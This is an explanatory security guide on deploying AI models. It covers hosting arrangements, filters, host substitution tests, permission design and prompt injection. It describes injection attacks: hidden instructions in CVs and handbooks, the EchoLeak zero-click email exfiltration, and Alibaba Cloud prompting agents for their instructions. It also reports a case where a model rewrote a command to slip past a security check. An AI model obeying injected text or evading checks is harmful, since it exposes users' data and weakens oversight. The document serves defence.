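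Attackers can sometimes tamper with a model even when its server accepts connections only from the local machine. In DNS rebinding, a malicious website changes the IP address its domain name points to, so that a visitor's browser sends requests to a program on the visitor's own machine. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used this technique and a flaw in an NVIDIA product to reach Ollama and make a lasting change to a model's behaviour. Running a few test questions with known answers each day might reveal such a change, but probably not one that appears only in response to a trigger.

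Theft of the weights matters less to a deployer hosting an unmodified open-weight model than to the supplier of a closed model, because anyone can already download the open weights. It matters more if the deployer has fine-tuned the model on its own support conversations, since a thief might recover some of those conversations from the weights.

### Rebuilding the missing safeguards

A downloaded model comes without the supplier's filters. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it warned in the model card, which describes a model and its tests, that in some contexts developers "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. Other suppliers may give deployers less information. Z.ai, as mentioned earlier, had published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2.

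Not every deployer has to rebuild every filter an API supplier runs. Filters against biological weapons would add little to an HR assistant that only employees can use. It has more use for a filter that looks for hidden instructions in uploaded CVs and one that blocks answers containing bank details. A public chatbot is open to strangers who may want to misuse it, so it needs filters closer to an API supplier's.

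Deployers can also download models made for filtering. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and the text to judge, and produces a verdict with its reasoning. A deployer can therefore change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. Reasoning before each verdict adds delay, so OpenAI recommends the model where speed matters less than a good, explainable decision.

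How much employees notice the delay depends on what the filter checks and when it runs. If the filter must check a question before the main model starts, its whole running time is added to the wait. Running both at once shortens the wait but wastes computation whenever the filter rejects a question. The delay from a filter on answers is harder to hide, because the application must either hold back the full answer until the check is complete or show text that it may have to withdraw.

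False alarms can outnumber real attacks. Suppose employees ask 2,000 questions a day, two of which are attacks, and the filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless questions. It will block about 20 harmless questions and at most two attacks. Adding a second filter that checks answers, with the same error rate, could nearly double the number of employees affected. A deployer can measure false alarms beforehand by running the filter for a week without blocking anything and reading what it would have stopped.

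Filters are also open to attack, since they read the attacker's text. Cisco tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models and found that they only sometimes resisted attacks better than the ordinary gpt-oss models, and that size made more difference. But Cisco tested how well the bare models themselves resisted attacks, and OpenAI intends the safeguard models for classifying content, so the result is weak evidence of how many attacks they would catch as filters. A deployer should test the filter and the main model together, with attacks aimed at each.

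### Monitoring and sensitive logs

Monitoring has to be in place before an attack. JFrog's advisory on LMCache gave operators no way to tell whether someone had already attacked their server. Only a company that had kept its own connection records could investigate.

Outgoing connections are among the most useful things to watch, because a model server has few reasons to start any. Sysdig says the serving program should make no connections to internal addresses in normal operation, so even one deserves an alert. A deployer with a separate cache or database would have to make an exception for it. Failed logins, unusual numbers of requests from one account and unexplained restarts also deserve alerts, if someone is on duty to receive them.

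The deployer now owns the logs and must protect them. If they include the text of questions, they may record an employee's illness or a planned dismissal. They can also contain secrets that nobody meant to keep. NEAR AI, for example, found two customers' API keys in the logs exposed in its breach. The deployer can reduce the harm by removing keys before storing the logs, restricting access and deleting entries on a schedule, much as it would expect a supplier to do.

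### Flaws in weights that a supplier cannot recall

A supplier that finds a weakness in its model cannot repair the copies that others have downloaded. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card for gpt-oss that it cannot add protections or revoke access after release. CoSAI makes model providers responsible for publishing new versions and disclosing vulnerabilities, but a deployer still has to read the announcements and act on them.

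Ordinary patching tools may not detect that a model is vulnerable to a new jailbreak, because they compare installed software with lists of known flaws, and such a model will not normally be listed. The deployer should therefore assign someone to follow the supplier's announcements and independent test results for the exact model in use.

A newer version of a model can be less safe than the one it replaces. Independent tests of GLM-5.3, for example, were less favourable than those of GLM-5.2, so a deployer that upgraded automatically might have made its assistant weaker. It is better to test the new weights alongside the old ones and keep the old file in case the upgrade needs reversing. If neither version is acceptable, the deployer can add a filter for the weakness or take the assistant out of use.

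### Own machines and rented machines

A company that self-hosts on its own hardware also has to lock the server room, update the firmware, destroy old disks and replace broken graphics processors. On rented machines, the cloud company does this work and secures the virtualisation software, which divides a physical computer among customers. The deployer still has to do all ten tasks. A cloud company will not normally close a port that its customer has opened, and SentinelOne found that 32% of the open Ollama servers were on the networks of the largest cloud companies.

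Renting also creates a risk from cloud credentials. Programs on a rented machine can request credentials for the customer's storage and other services from an internal address called the metadata service. The LMDeploy attacker requested these first. Sysdig warns that machines serving models often have broad permissions, so the theft could compromise the whole cloud account. On Amazon's cloud, the deployer can configure the metadata service to require a session token, which an attacker who can only make the server open a link cannot obtain. Sysdig considers this the most worthwhile single defence against this type of flaw. The deployer should also give the machine permission to read its model file and little else.

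The cloud company's staff are also a concern, because they control the hardware that holds the data in memory. OWASP therefore calls a model in a private cloud secure "if the cloud provider is trusted".

### Which arrangement is safer

OWASP ranks running an open-weight model on the deployer's own premises as the most secure way to use a ready-made model. This is nearly the opposite of Microsoft's advice, described earlier, to start with finished services.

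OWASP is concerned that an outside host receives sensitive data in readable form, an exposure that self-hosting removes. Microsoft is instead concerned that customers do security work badly or not at all, and a finished service removes much of that work.

The thousands of open Ollama servers lend some support to Microsoft's position, since most of their owners probably did not intend to let strangers use a model for free. But a scan cannot find well-isolated servers, so it cannot show what proportion of self-hosting companies make this mistake. Hosting companies make mistakes too, as DeepSeek's unprotected database and the breach at NEAR AI showed. Settling the question would require breach rates for similar organisations under each arrangement, and a handful of incidents is too few to estimate them.

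OWASP's ranking holds only if the deployer does the work competently. OWASP acknowledges that a smaller self-hosted model will typically perform less well. This can become a security problem because, as OWASP warns elsewhere, employees without a good approved tool are tempted to use public chatbots. If the HR assistant is so poor that a manager pastes an employee's file into a free service instead, the data leaves the company even though the deployer hosts its own model.

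Staffing is probably the best guide to whether a company should host the model itself. The attack on NEAR AI happened on a Sunday, and the attack on LMDeploy came within a day of the public advisory. A hospital that must keep records in-house and has engineers on call has good reason to follow OWASP. A company of twenty people with nobody to patch a server at the weekend would usually be safer with a reputable API supplier, unless it handles data that cannot leave the company. A company can also self-host a model for its most sensitive requests and send the rest to an API, but it must then do all ten tasks for the first model and check the supplier of the second.

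## When a third company hosts the model

A company that wants an open-weight model but cannot staff the ten tasks of self-hosting can pay a third company to do most of them. It then depends on both the supplier, which trained the model, and the host, which runs the model but usually knows little about its training. Cloud companies also sell access to closed models, and in that case the supplier may keep much more of the work.

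### An open-weight model on a cloud service

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many suppliers through its Amazon Bedrock service. If the HR assistant uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models there, AWS loads the weights, patches the serving software and protects the machines. AWS accepts responsibility for this infrastructure in its *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock*, but leaves customers to take account of how sensitive their data is.

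The employee's question reaches AWS in readable form. AWS does not pass it on to Alibaba, so Alibaba cannot filter it or notice misuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may run automated checks for breaches of its own policies or the supplier's. These checks are meant to find customers who misuse the model, and they do little to protect a customer from an attacker.

AWS sells Guardrails, a set of filters for harmful content, personal information and prompt attacks. The customer chooses the thresholds. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* advertises that Guardrails blocks "up to 88%" of harmful content, which is a vendor's best-case figure. A deployer that never sets up Guardrails should assume that its only safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

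Microsoft divides the work in much the same way when it runs other companies' models in Foundry. Microsoft manages the machines and the API and acts as data processor, the party that handles personal data on the customer's behalf. The supplier's accountability for the model and its answers depends on the model's licence. Suppliers of open-weight models often have very little accountability, because open licences commonly disclaim all warranties.

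### Closed models sold through a cloud

A deployer can buy Anthropic's Claude through a cloud company in several ways, and the host is not always the company that sends the bill:

- On Bedrock, AWS runs the model, but Anthropic is the seller and the customer accepts Anthropic's terms.
- Claude Platform on AWS is a separate product. Under the service terms of AWS (2026), Anthropic processes the customer's data outside AWS, in a location that Anthropic chooses.
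- In Foundry, Anthropic operates the model even when the machines belong to Microsoft, as Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* explains. Customers can also choose a version that runs at Anthropic.

An entry such as "Claude, through AWS" in a responsibility matrix is too vague because it could describe either of the first two arrangements. The table compares three arrangements in which the cloud company does supply the machines.

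| | Qwen on Bedrock | Claude on Bedrock | Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secures the machines | AWS | AWS | Microsoft |
| Operates the model | AWS | AWS | Anthropic |
| Filters requests | AWS, as the customer configures | AWS, as the customer configures, plus misuse classifiers for some models | Anthropic's safety systems, plus any the customer adds |
| Receives the inputs | AWS | AWS | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines |
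| Monitors misuse | AWS | AWS, partly on Anthropic's conditions | Anthropic |
| Answers for flaws in the model | Alibaba, within an open licence | Anthropic, within its terms | Anthropic, within its terms |
| Likely source of a warning about a flaw | Alibaba's public announcements | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Some of these entries can change while the model and the host stay the same. When Claude Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic for the 30-day retention and review described earlier. For every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). By October, AWS had taken over the review. AWS staff may now read the retained text, and Anthropic does not receive it, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS's general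 promise never to share inputs with model suppliers is therefore accurate now, but it would have been wrong for Fable 5 in June.

The supplier's conditions also explain why AWS treats models on the same service differently. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS retains only the traffic that classifiers have flagged, and it exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from this rule. A supplier can insist on monitoring for a closed model because it can refuse to let a cloud company offer the model, but it gives up that power once it publishes a model's weights.

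It is less clear where flagged text goes in Foundry. InfoQ (2026) reported in July, citing Microsoft's documentation, that text flagged by the safety systems could leave Azure for review by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* states that flagged text is stored on Azure and that only operational data, such as classifier scores and billing records, is held elsewhere. The accounts may differ because the arrangement has changed, or because Anthropic's reviewers can open text that remains on Azure. InfoQ also quotes an anonymous consultant who said that a client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how they handle data. A deployer with similar concerns should ask Microsoft and Anthropic where flagged text is stored and who can open it.

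### What the hosts disclaim

AWS classes models made by other companies as "Third-Party Content". ConductAtlas' *Bedrock third-party model terms apply*, a record from a document-tracking service, shows that the clause was still in force in the 1 October version. Under its customer agreement, AWS (2026) gives no warranty for third-party content, including any warranty that it is free of harmful components. For most claims, AWS also limits damages to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

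A host can sell a model without promising anything about its weights. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* names AWS as the seller of the Qwen models but lists them as third-party content. If a backdoor in Qwen's weights made the HR assistant disclose salaries, AWS would have made no promise about those weights.

The suppliers of closed models limit their promises too. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock provide the service "as is" and have a similar 12-month limit. Cohere accepts no responsibility for what happens to customers' data on the host's service, which is reasonable because Cohere does not normally receive that data.

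Microsoft separates the models it sells directly from those of partners and the wider community. It calls the second group "Non-Microsoft Products" and leaves support to their suppliers, who offer varying levels of service. It is therefore worth checking whether Microsoft sells a model directly before choosing between two similar entries in the catalogue.

The host's promise to keep the service running can exclude some failures of the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* excludes failures caused by underlying software that makes a model crash repeatedly or stop working. If an attacker found a request that reliably crashed one model, the customer might get no credit for the outage unless AWS chose to give one.

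Such disclaimers are common in software contracts and don't show that these companies run models badly, but they leave a gap in the duty to warn customers about flaws. In its customer agreement, AWS agrees to give notice before it withdraws a major function, but not to give notice of a flaw in a model. Anthropic's Bedrock terms require customers to report a compromised account promptly, but don't require Anthropic to report a weakness in Claude.

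### Whether the model is the one named

A deployer that hosts the model itself can check the hash of the file it loads, and one that uses the supplier's API has to trust only the supplier. When a third company hosts the model, that company decides what actually runs, even though the model carries the supplier's name. The host might compress the weights to save memory, use the wrong settings, or answer with a cheaper model. Any of these could invalidate the deployer's refusal and injection tests, because the deployer ran them on something else.

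The risk is greater with a relay, a company that forwards requests to other hosts, because it can also rewrite the request or switch the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement study that found false claims about models at a meaningful scale among "shadow APIs", or unofficial resellers. This is not evidence against the large cloud companies, which have more to lose from making false claims.

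Many differences have innocent causes, and a model can perform worse even when the host has loaded exactly the right weights. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant share of the odd results users reported for its Kimi models to wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks each word. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes tool-calling problems linked to outdated chat templates, the rules for arranging messages into the text the model reads.

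### Moonshot's comparison of hosts

In November 2025, Moonshot AI published a comparison of companies that hosted two of its models. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent 4,000 requests to each host and compared the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. It measured whether the hosted model called a tool in the same cases and whether each call had the format the tool required.

The first measure is an F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Precision, *P*, is the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made. Recall, *R*, is the share of the official API's tool calls that the host also made. The model's choices are partly random, so Moonshot's own API averaged only 76% when compared with itself. Moonshot therefore accepted any score above 73%.

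| Service running Kimi K2 Thinking | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own API | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | Above 73% | 100% |
| Google Vertex | Above 73% | 85.8% |
| Together | Above 73% | 84.6% |
| NovitaAI | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | 68.1% | 83.1% |

Nine of the eleven outside hosts passed the first measure. The model made 3,657 tool calls when hosted by Chutes, compared with 1,958 through Moonshot's API. Extra calls are a security matter for an assistant that can file forms, because they may be actions that nobody wanted, whereas a call in the wrong format would more often fail.

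The results for the other model, Kimi K2 0905, suggest that much of the problem came from shared software. Four hosts formatted between 72.0% and 72.9% of their calls correctly, and the serving program SGLang, which Moonshot tested alongside them, formatted 73.1% correctly. Moonshot's API also corrected malformed tool identifiers before they reached the model, a step that is not part of the weights. A good result on one model did not guarantee a good result on the other, as DeepInfra scored 100% on K2 0905 but 86.9% on K2 Thinking in tests dated the same day.

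Moonshot sells access to these models, so it benefits when other hosts do badly, but it released the test program and half of the test requests, which lets anyone repeat much of the work. The figures are a year old, and hosts may have fixed their errors. Moonshot has since released a broader test with six checks, including long mathematics problems meant to expose damage from compression that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which is too much for most deployers to repeat weekly.

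### Why compression is hard to detect

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tested several ways to catch a host that substitutes a model. In one, they trained classifiers to tell four original models from compressed copies, using 10,000 texts from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same method had been about 98% accurate at telling apart unrelated models and about 80% accurate with larger and smaller models from one series.

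Asking the model what it is did not help either. Models usually gave the right family name, but fewer than 5% of answers about size or compression were correct, and a hidden system prompt could make a model give another company's name. Ordinary capability tests were too coarse to detect compression. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its compressed copy 77.8%.

A statistical comparison of the answers could detect that a host had replaced a large model with a compressed copy if the host used the copy for every request. If the host used it for only 20% of requests, the test flagged the host about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. For a smaller model, the test missed more than 80% of complete substitutions.

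A deployer also can't check which model a host is running just by looking for identical answers. Cai and colleagues switched off random word choice and sent 100 questions to several API services, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Differences in hardware and software were probably enough to change the answers. The probabilities a model assigns to each word are more informative, but many hosts don't reveal them, and the deployer needs its own copy of the model for comparison.

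### A test for substitution, step by step

Miao and colleagues designed a cheaper test based on biases in how models make random choices. When asked to pick a number at random, one model may choose 7 far more often than another.

1. The deployer prepares five questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as numbers, letters or colours.
2. It asks a service it trusts each question 1,000 times and counts the answers. Answers that break the format go in a category of their own.
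3. It asks the host under test each question 50 times, with the same settings.
4. For each question, a chi-squared test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both services ran the same model in the same way.
5. The deployer combines the five p-values, *p*₁ to *p*₅, by averaging tan[π(½ − *p*)] over them. If the average is *T*, the combined p-value is ½ − arctan(*T*)/π. A result of 0.05 or less counts as an alarm.

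Suppose the trusted service answers "7" 600 times out of 1,000 and the host does so 20 times out of 50. If all other answers count as one category, the p-value for this question is about 0.005. Even if the other four questions have p-values of 0.5, the combined value is about 0.025, which raises the alarm. One question can be enough because the formula gives most weight to small p-values.

The researchers had each of 16 models pose as each of the others and repeated each test 1,000 times. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. One test cost less than five cents, and collecting the trusted answers cost at most 96 cents per model.

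An alarm may mean that the host changed the model's settings or system prompt rather than the model itself. When the researchers made such changes but kept the same model, the test often raised an alarm. With DeepSeek Flash, a request for a different answer format almost always triggered one. The deployer still learns that the service differs from the one it approved, but has to ask the host why.

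Passing the test is weaker evidence. A host that recognises the five questions could send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. The test also missed some large changes of settings. More importantly, none of the 16 models was a compressed copy of another, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test can detect a compressed copy, which most of Cai and colleagues' methods failed to detect. Because the threshold is 0.05, a deployer that tested an honest host every week should expect two or three false alarms a year.

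Remote attestation that covers the weights would reveal a substitution, but only if the host offers attestation. Cai and colleagues measured how running a small model inside a trusted execution environment affected its speed. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%, though the first word took 16% longer to arrive.

### The supplier of an open-weight model

The supplier of an open-weight model usually has no contract with the deployer beyond a public licence and cannot see how the deployer uses the model. AWS reserves the right to share some usage information with suppliers, but not customers' content, so a supplier would not learn from it that its model had started following instructions hidden in CVs. Moonshot had to test other hosts through their APIs, much as a customer would.

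Moonshot now gives hosts early access to new models and works with the developers of serving software to correct errors. It also plans a public ranking of hosts. Hosts can ignore these voluntary efforts and keep offering the model as long as they respect the licence.

If the HR assistant's deployer discovers a weakness in such a model, it can tell the host, which has disclaimed responsibility for the model, or the supplier, which has no obligation to the deployer. If the supplier discovers the weakness first, it doesn't know whom to warn. The deployer therefore has to follow the supplier's announcements itself, as it would if it hosted the model, but it can't install the new weights and has to wait for the host to load them. Until then, it can only add its own protections, switch hosts or turn the assistant off.

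## What stays with the deployer under every arrangement

A deployer needs its own protections under every hosting arrangement, because some controls depend on facts that suppliers and hosts do not have. When a request about salaries reaches an API, the host can see which company's key was used, but not whether the person asking is the payroll manager or an intern, or which documents that person may read. The host also cannot tell that a day's leave is easy to cancel, while changing the account that receives an employee's wages could cost the employee a month's pay.

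The deployer could send these facts with each request and ask the host to enforce them. But the deployer would still have to establish who the user is and write the rules, and a mistake in either would make the enforcement ineffective. Even a company that buys a finished HR assistant has to specify who works in payroll.

### What the model can read and do

The application determines which tools the model has and what each can do. A tool for looking up leave balances can take the employee's identity from her login and accept no other name. The model then cannot request a colleague's balance, whether by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. Developers usually go wrong by connecting a general tool, such as one that runs any database query, to avoid writing ten narrow ones.

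Deployers likewise need to restrict which files a model can read. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the variables set on the computer and leaked live passwords, with no attacker involved. Over ten sessions, the assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files despite past warnings. The deployer's control failed because the assistant could open files containing live passwords, and the remedy is to store passwords where it cannot read them.

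Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that can access private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send data out. An HR assistant that opens personnel files, reads CVs and sends email does all three. The deployer can split it in two so the part that reads CVs cannot open personnel files.

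### Permissions and retrieved documents

An employee might tell an AI assistant that she is now an executive and ask for the strategic plan. AWS's *Safeguard your generative AI workloads from prompt injections* gives a similar example. The model may accept her claim, but if the application fetches documents using the rights in her login token, which the company's identity system has signed, nothing she types can change those rights. Many assistants instead use one account that can open everything and a system prompt that tells the model what each user may see. AWS acknowledges that system prompts do not give absolute control.

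The application should apply the same rights to documents before it searches the index. When it builds the index, it stores each passage with a list of the groups that may read the source document. When the employee asks a question, it takes her groups from the login token and searches only the passages those groups may read. The model never receives a colleague's file, so it cannot disclose the contents. This fails if the lists go out of date. An employee who leaves the payroll team on Monday can still retrieve salary passages until the application next copies the permissions. It also fails if the original permissions were wrong, and an assistant makes a carelessly shared folder much easier to find.

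These rights do not fully protect against a malicious document. In another of AWS's examples, someone uploads a false supplement to the employee handbook, with hidden text telling the HR chatbot to reveal salaries. The chatbot has no salaries to reveal when an ordinary employee asks a question, but when the payroll manager asks, its input may include both the salaries and the hidden instruction. The deployer therefore has to control who can add documents to the index, as well as who can read them.

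A permission check must also work when the model rewords a command. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests, describes a faulty security check that blocked the model's version-control commands. The model rewrote a routine command so that the check would not detect it, and a separate safeguard then blocked the command. Anthropic saw such behaviour in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, but no attacker was involved. Withholding the permission from the model's account is therefore a stronger control than searching its commands for forbidden text.

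### Answers on their way to a browser or database

A model's answer may contain text that an attacker chose, so the application should treat it as untrusted. Before the application displays an answer on a web page, it has to encode any characters that the browser would otherwise run as code. Links and images need separate treatment. A browser normally loads an image as soon as the page appears, and if the image's address contains private data, that data goes to whoever owns the address. The application can prevent this by showing links and images only from approved sites.

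Many databases accept queries in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker enters text in a form, the application pastes it into a query, and the database runs part of it as a command. The well-established defence is a parameterised query, in which the application sends the command with blanks for the values. The database parses the command before filling in the blanks, so it never runs the values as commands. This defence works as well for a value supplied by a model, such as a date, as for one entered in a web form. If the model writes the whole query, the deployer has to rely on a database account that can read only the necessary tables.

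### Whether prompt injection resembles SQL injection

AWS's *Prompt injection security*, a page of the Bedrock documentation, makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection. Amazon provides secure database engines, but customers have to prevent SQL injection in their own applications. According to AWS, Bedrock likewise provides a secure foundation, and customers have to prevent prompt injection in their own code.

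According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought two years earlier that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025, David C, one of the agency's technical directors, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. A database processes commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can keep them apart whatever the attacker enters. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training, filters and labels can make it less likely to follow an instruction in a document, but nothing in the model enforces the separation between instructions and data.

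If David C is right, AWS's division of responsibility loses its justification. It is fair to blame a customer for an SQL injection because the database comes with a working defence that the customer only had to use, but Bedrock has no equivalent. AWS's documentation advises customers to remove special characters and use parameterised queries, but a hidden instruction can be an ordinary sentence with no special characters. Its article on safeguards likens parameterised queries to prompt templates, which confine the user's text to marked slots, but the model still processes the template and the slots as one text. David C recommends similar marking only as a way to make attacks harder.

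AWS also offers a check for agents that uses a model to classify whether the user's input is safe. This check is poorly suited to detecting an instruction hidden in a CV, because the recruiter's own question would be harmless.

AWS's position still has some merit. AWS did not train Qwen or Claude and cannot remove the weakness from them. Only the customer decides whether an assistant that reads strangers' CVs can also open personnel files. If "preventing" meant limiting the damage, the customer would be the right owner, and AWS's signed-token example is good advice for doing so.

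David C would instead compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". The designer should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and restrict the tools with ordinary code. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a CV would have only the rights of an outside applicant, so it could not open personnel files. He suggests that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

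The rule gets in the way of some useful tasks that combine outside text with privileges, such as an assistant reading a doctor's note and then filing sick leave. The deployer can divide such a task into steps. A model without tools extracts two dates from the note, ordinary code confirms that they are dates, and only the dates go on to the step that files the leave. Hidden text in the note could still produce false dates, but it could not make the assistant email the salary list.

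Restricting the model's privileges does not protect its answers either. In David C's example, a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model needs no tools to comply, so a recruiter still has to read the CVs.

### Four parties to one incident

CoSAI's framework divides accountability among four parties when a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for protections such as keeping its customers' systems separate, and the application developer for guardrails, input checks and data access controls. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having procedures for incidents.

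This is fairer than AWS's version because it requires something of the supplier, but the shares are unequal. A company that builds its own assistant is both the application developer and the deploying organisation, and if it hosts the model, it is also the platform provider. The model provider's share is hard to enforce. No supplier can promise that a model will never follow injected text, so the supplier can only be held to training the model to resist it and publishing honest test results, and an open licence may disclaim even those duties. CoSAI puts particular weight on the application developer, whose controls "should have prevented" the chatbot from reaching the data.

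The three positions are compatible if the responsibility matrix divides responsibility for prompt injection according to what each party can change. The supplier is responsible for how well the model resists injection, and the host for whether its filter works as described. The deployer is responsible for switching the filter on and for limiting what a successful attack can reach. The deployer can also use the published test results to choose a more resistant model.

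### How well the defences hold

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to have 13 models take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, conceal it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Agents that used tools, as the HR assistant does, failed more often (4.8%) than coding agents (2.5%).

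Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. When they reran attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 on the other models, the attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. They conclude that deployers need defences in the surrounding system as well as in the model. Several of the researchers work for companies whose models were in the contest, and their conclusion shifts work from those companies to their customers. However, the conclusion agrees with the NCSC's.

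A success rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers count and how many attempts they allow. The contest's 0.5% for Opus 4.5 counts every attempt, including clumsy ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test of the same model that used only very strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

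Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures, including results with and without added safeguards. It tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent in 2025, and VentureBeat reports its February 2026 results for Opus 4.6. The system card for Fable 5.1 has the newest figures in the table.

| Model and task | What the figure counts | Without added safeguards | With them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, using a browser | Share of attacks that succeed | 8.0% | 1.4% | Anthropic |
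| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Chance of a success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Fable 5.1, coding, earlier attack software | Share of attempts that succeed | 9.3% | 2.1% | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attack software | Share of attempts that succeed | 56.9% | 12.8% | Anthropic |
| Fable 5.1, operating a screen | Share of attempts that succeed | 0.07% | 0.07% | Anthropic |
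| Fable 5.1, using a browser | Share of attempts that succeed | 2.6% | 0% | Anthropic |

Fable 5.1's added safeguards are probes that inspect tool output before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a classifier also blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic describes these as features of its own products, such as Claude Code. A company that calls the model from its own application should plan for the higher figures unless Anthropic confirms that these safeguards also protect API customers.

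The two coding rows for Fable 5.1 differ only in the attack software. Without safeguards, the stronger software raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 2.7% to 90.9%. A low score may therefore only reflect a weak test attacker. Both versions of the software had trained on the same 40 scenarios they attacked and had 200 attempts at each, advantages few real attackers have.

Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 with the stronger software came through Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when a classifier blocks a request. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. API customers choose their own fallback model, so they need to test its resistance too. The fallback probably matters less for an HR assistant than for a coding agent, because questions about leave rarely set off a classifier for hacking.

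The best results raise the question of whether the NCSC's view is out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But in a later set of 110 scenarios in the Fable 5.1 system card, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in seven with safeguards off and in none with them on. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts also rose from 2.0% to 4.8% after Anthropic's report added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Changes in the test setup may explain some of the difference.

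Fable 5.1 did better on that benchmark, where attacks on it succeeded in five of 7,124 runs. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 1,000 such emails would have about an even chance of at least one success. By contrast, a parameterised query protects a database equally well however many times an attacker tries. The improvement is a good reason to choose a resistant model, but it does not create the boundary that David C found missing.

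Other suppliers' models did much worse in the comparison Anthropic published. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the best of them, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on long office tasks, reports successful attacks on models from every provider, though its publisher, PromptArmor, sells AI security services and benefits from such findings. Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a prize competition for attacks on complete agents as companies run them, which should be more informative for deployers than tests of bare models.

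### EchoLeak and attacks on working products

The best-known injection flaw in a commercial product is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An outsider with no account could extract private data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, found that the attack evaded both Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its removal of links, so the failure involved output handling as well as the model.

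Microsoft built and ran Copilot, so both controls that failed were Microsoft's, and it fixed the flaw. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that customers did not need to act and that there was no evidence of malicious use. By Willison's account, the security company Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and the fix was in place by 11 June. One fix protected every customer, which is an advantage of a finished product. But for about five months, customers could reduce the danger only by limiting what Copilot could read, and most would not have known they had a reason to do so.

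In a stranger case from December 2026, the injected text came from a cloud company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop. A deployer therefore cannot assume that text is trustworthy because it comes from a company it pays. Only Alibaba could end the practice, but a deployer whose agent could not open sensitive files risked exposing little.

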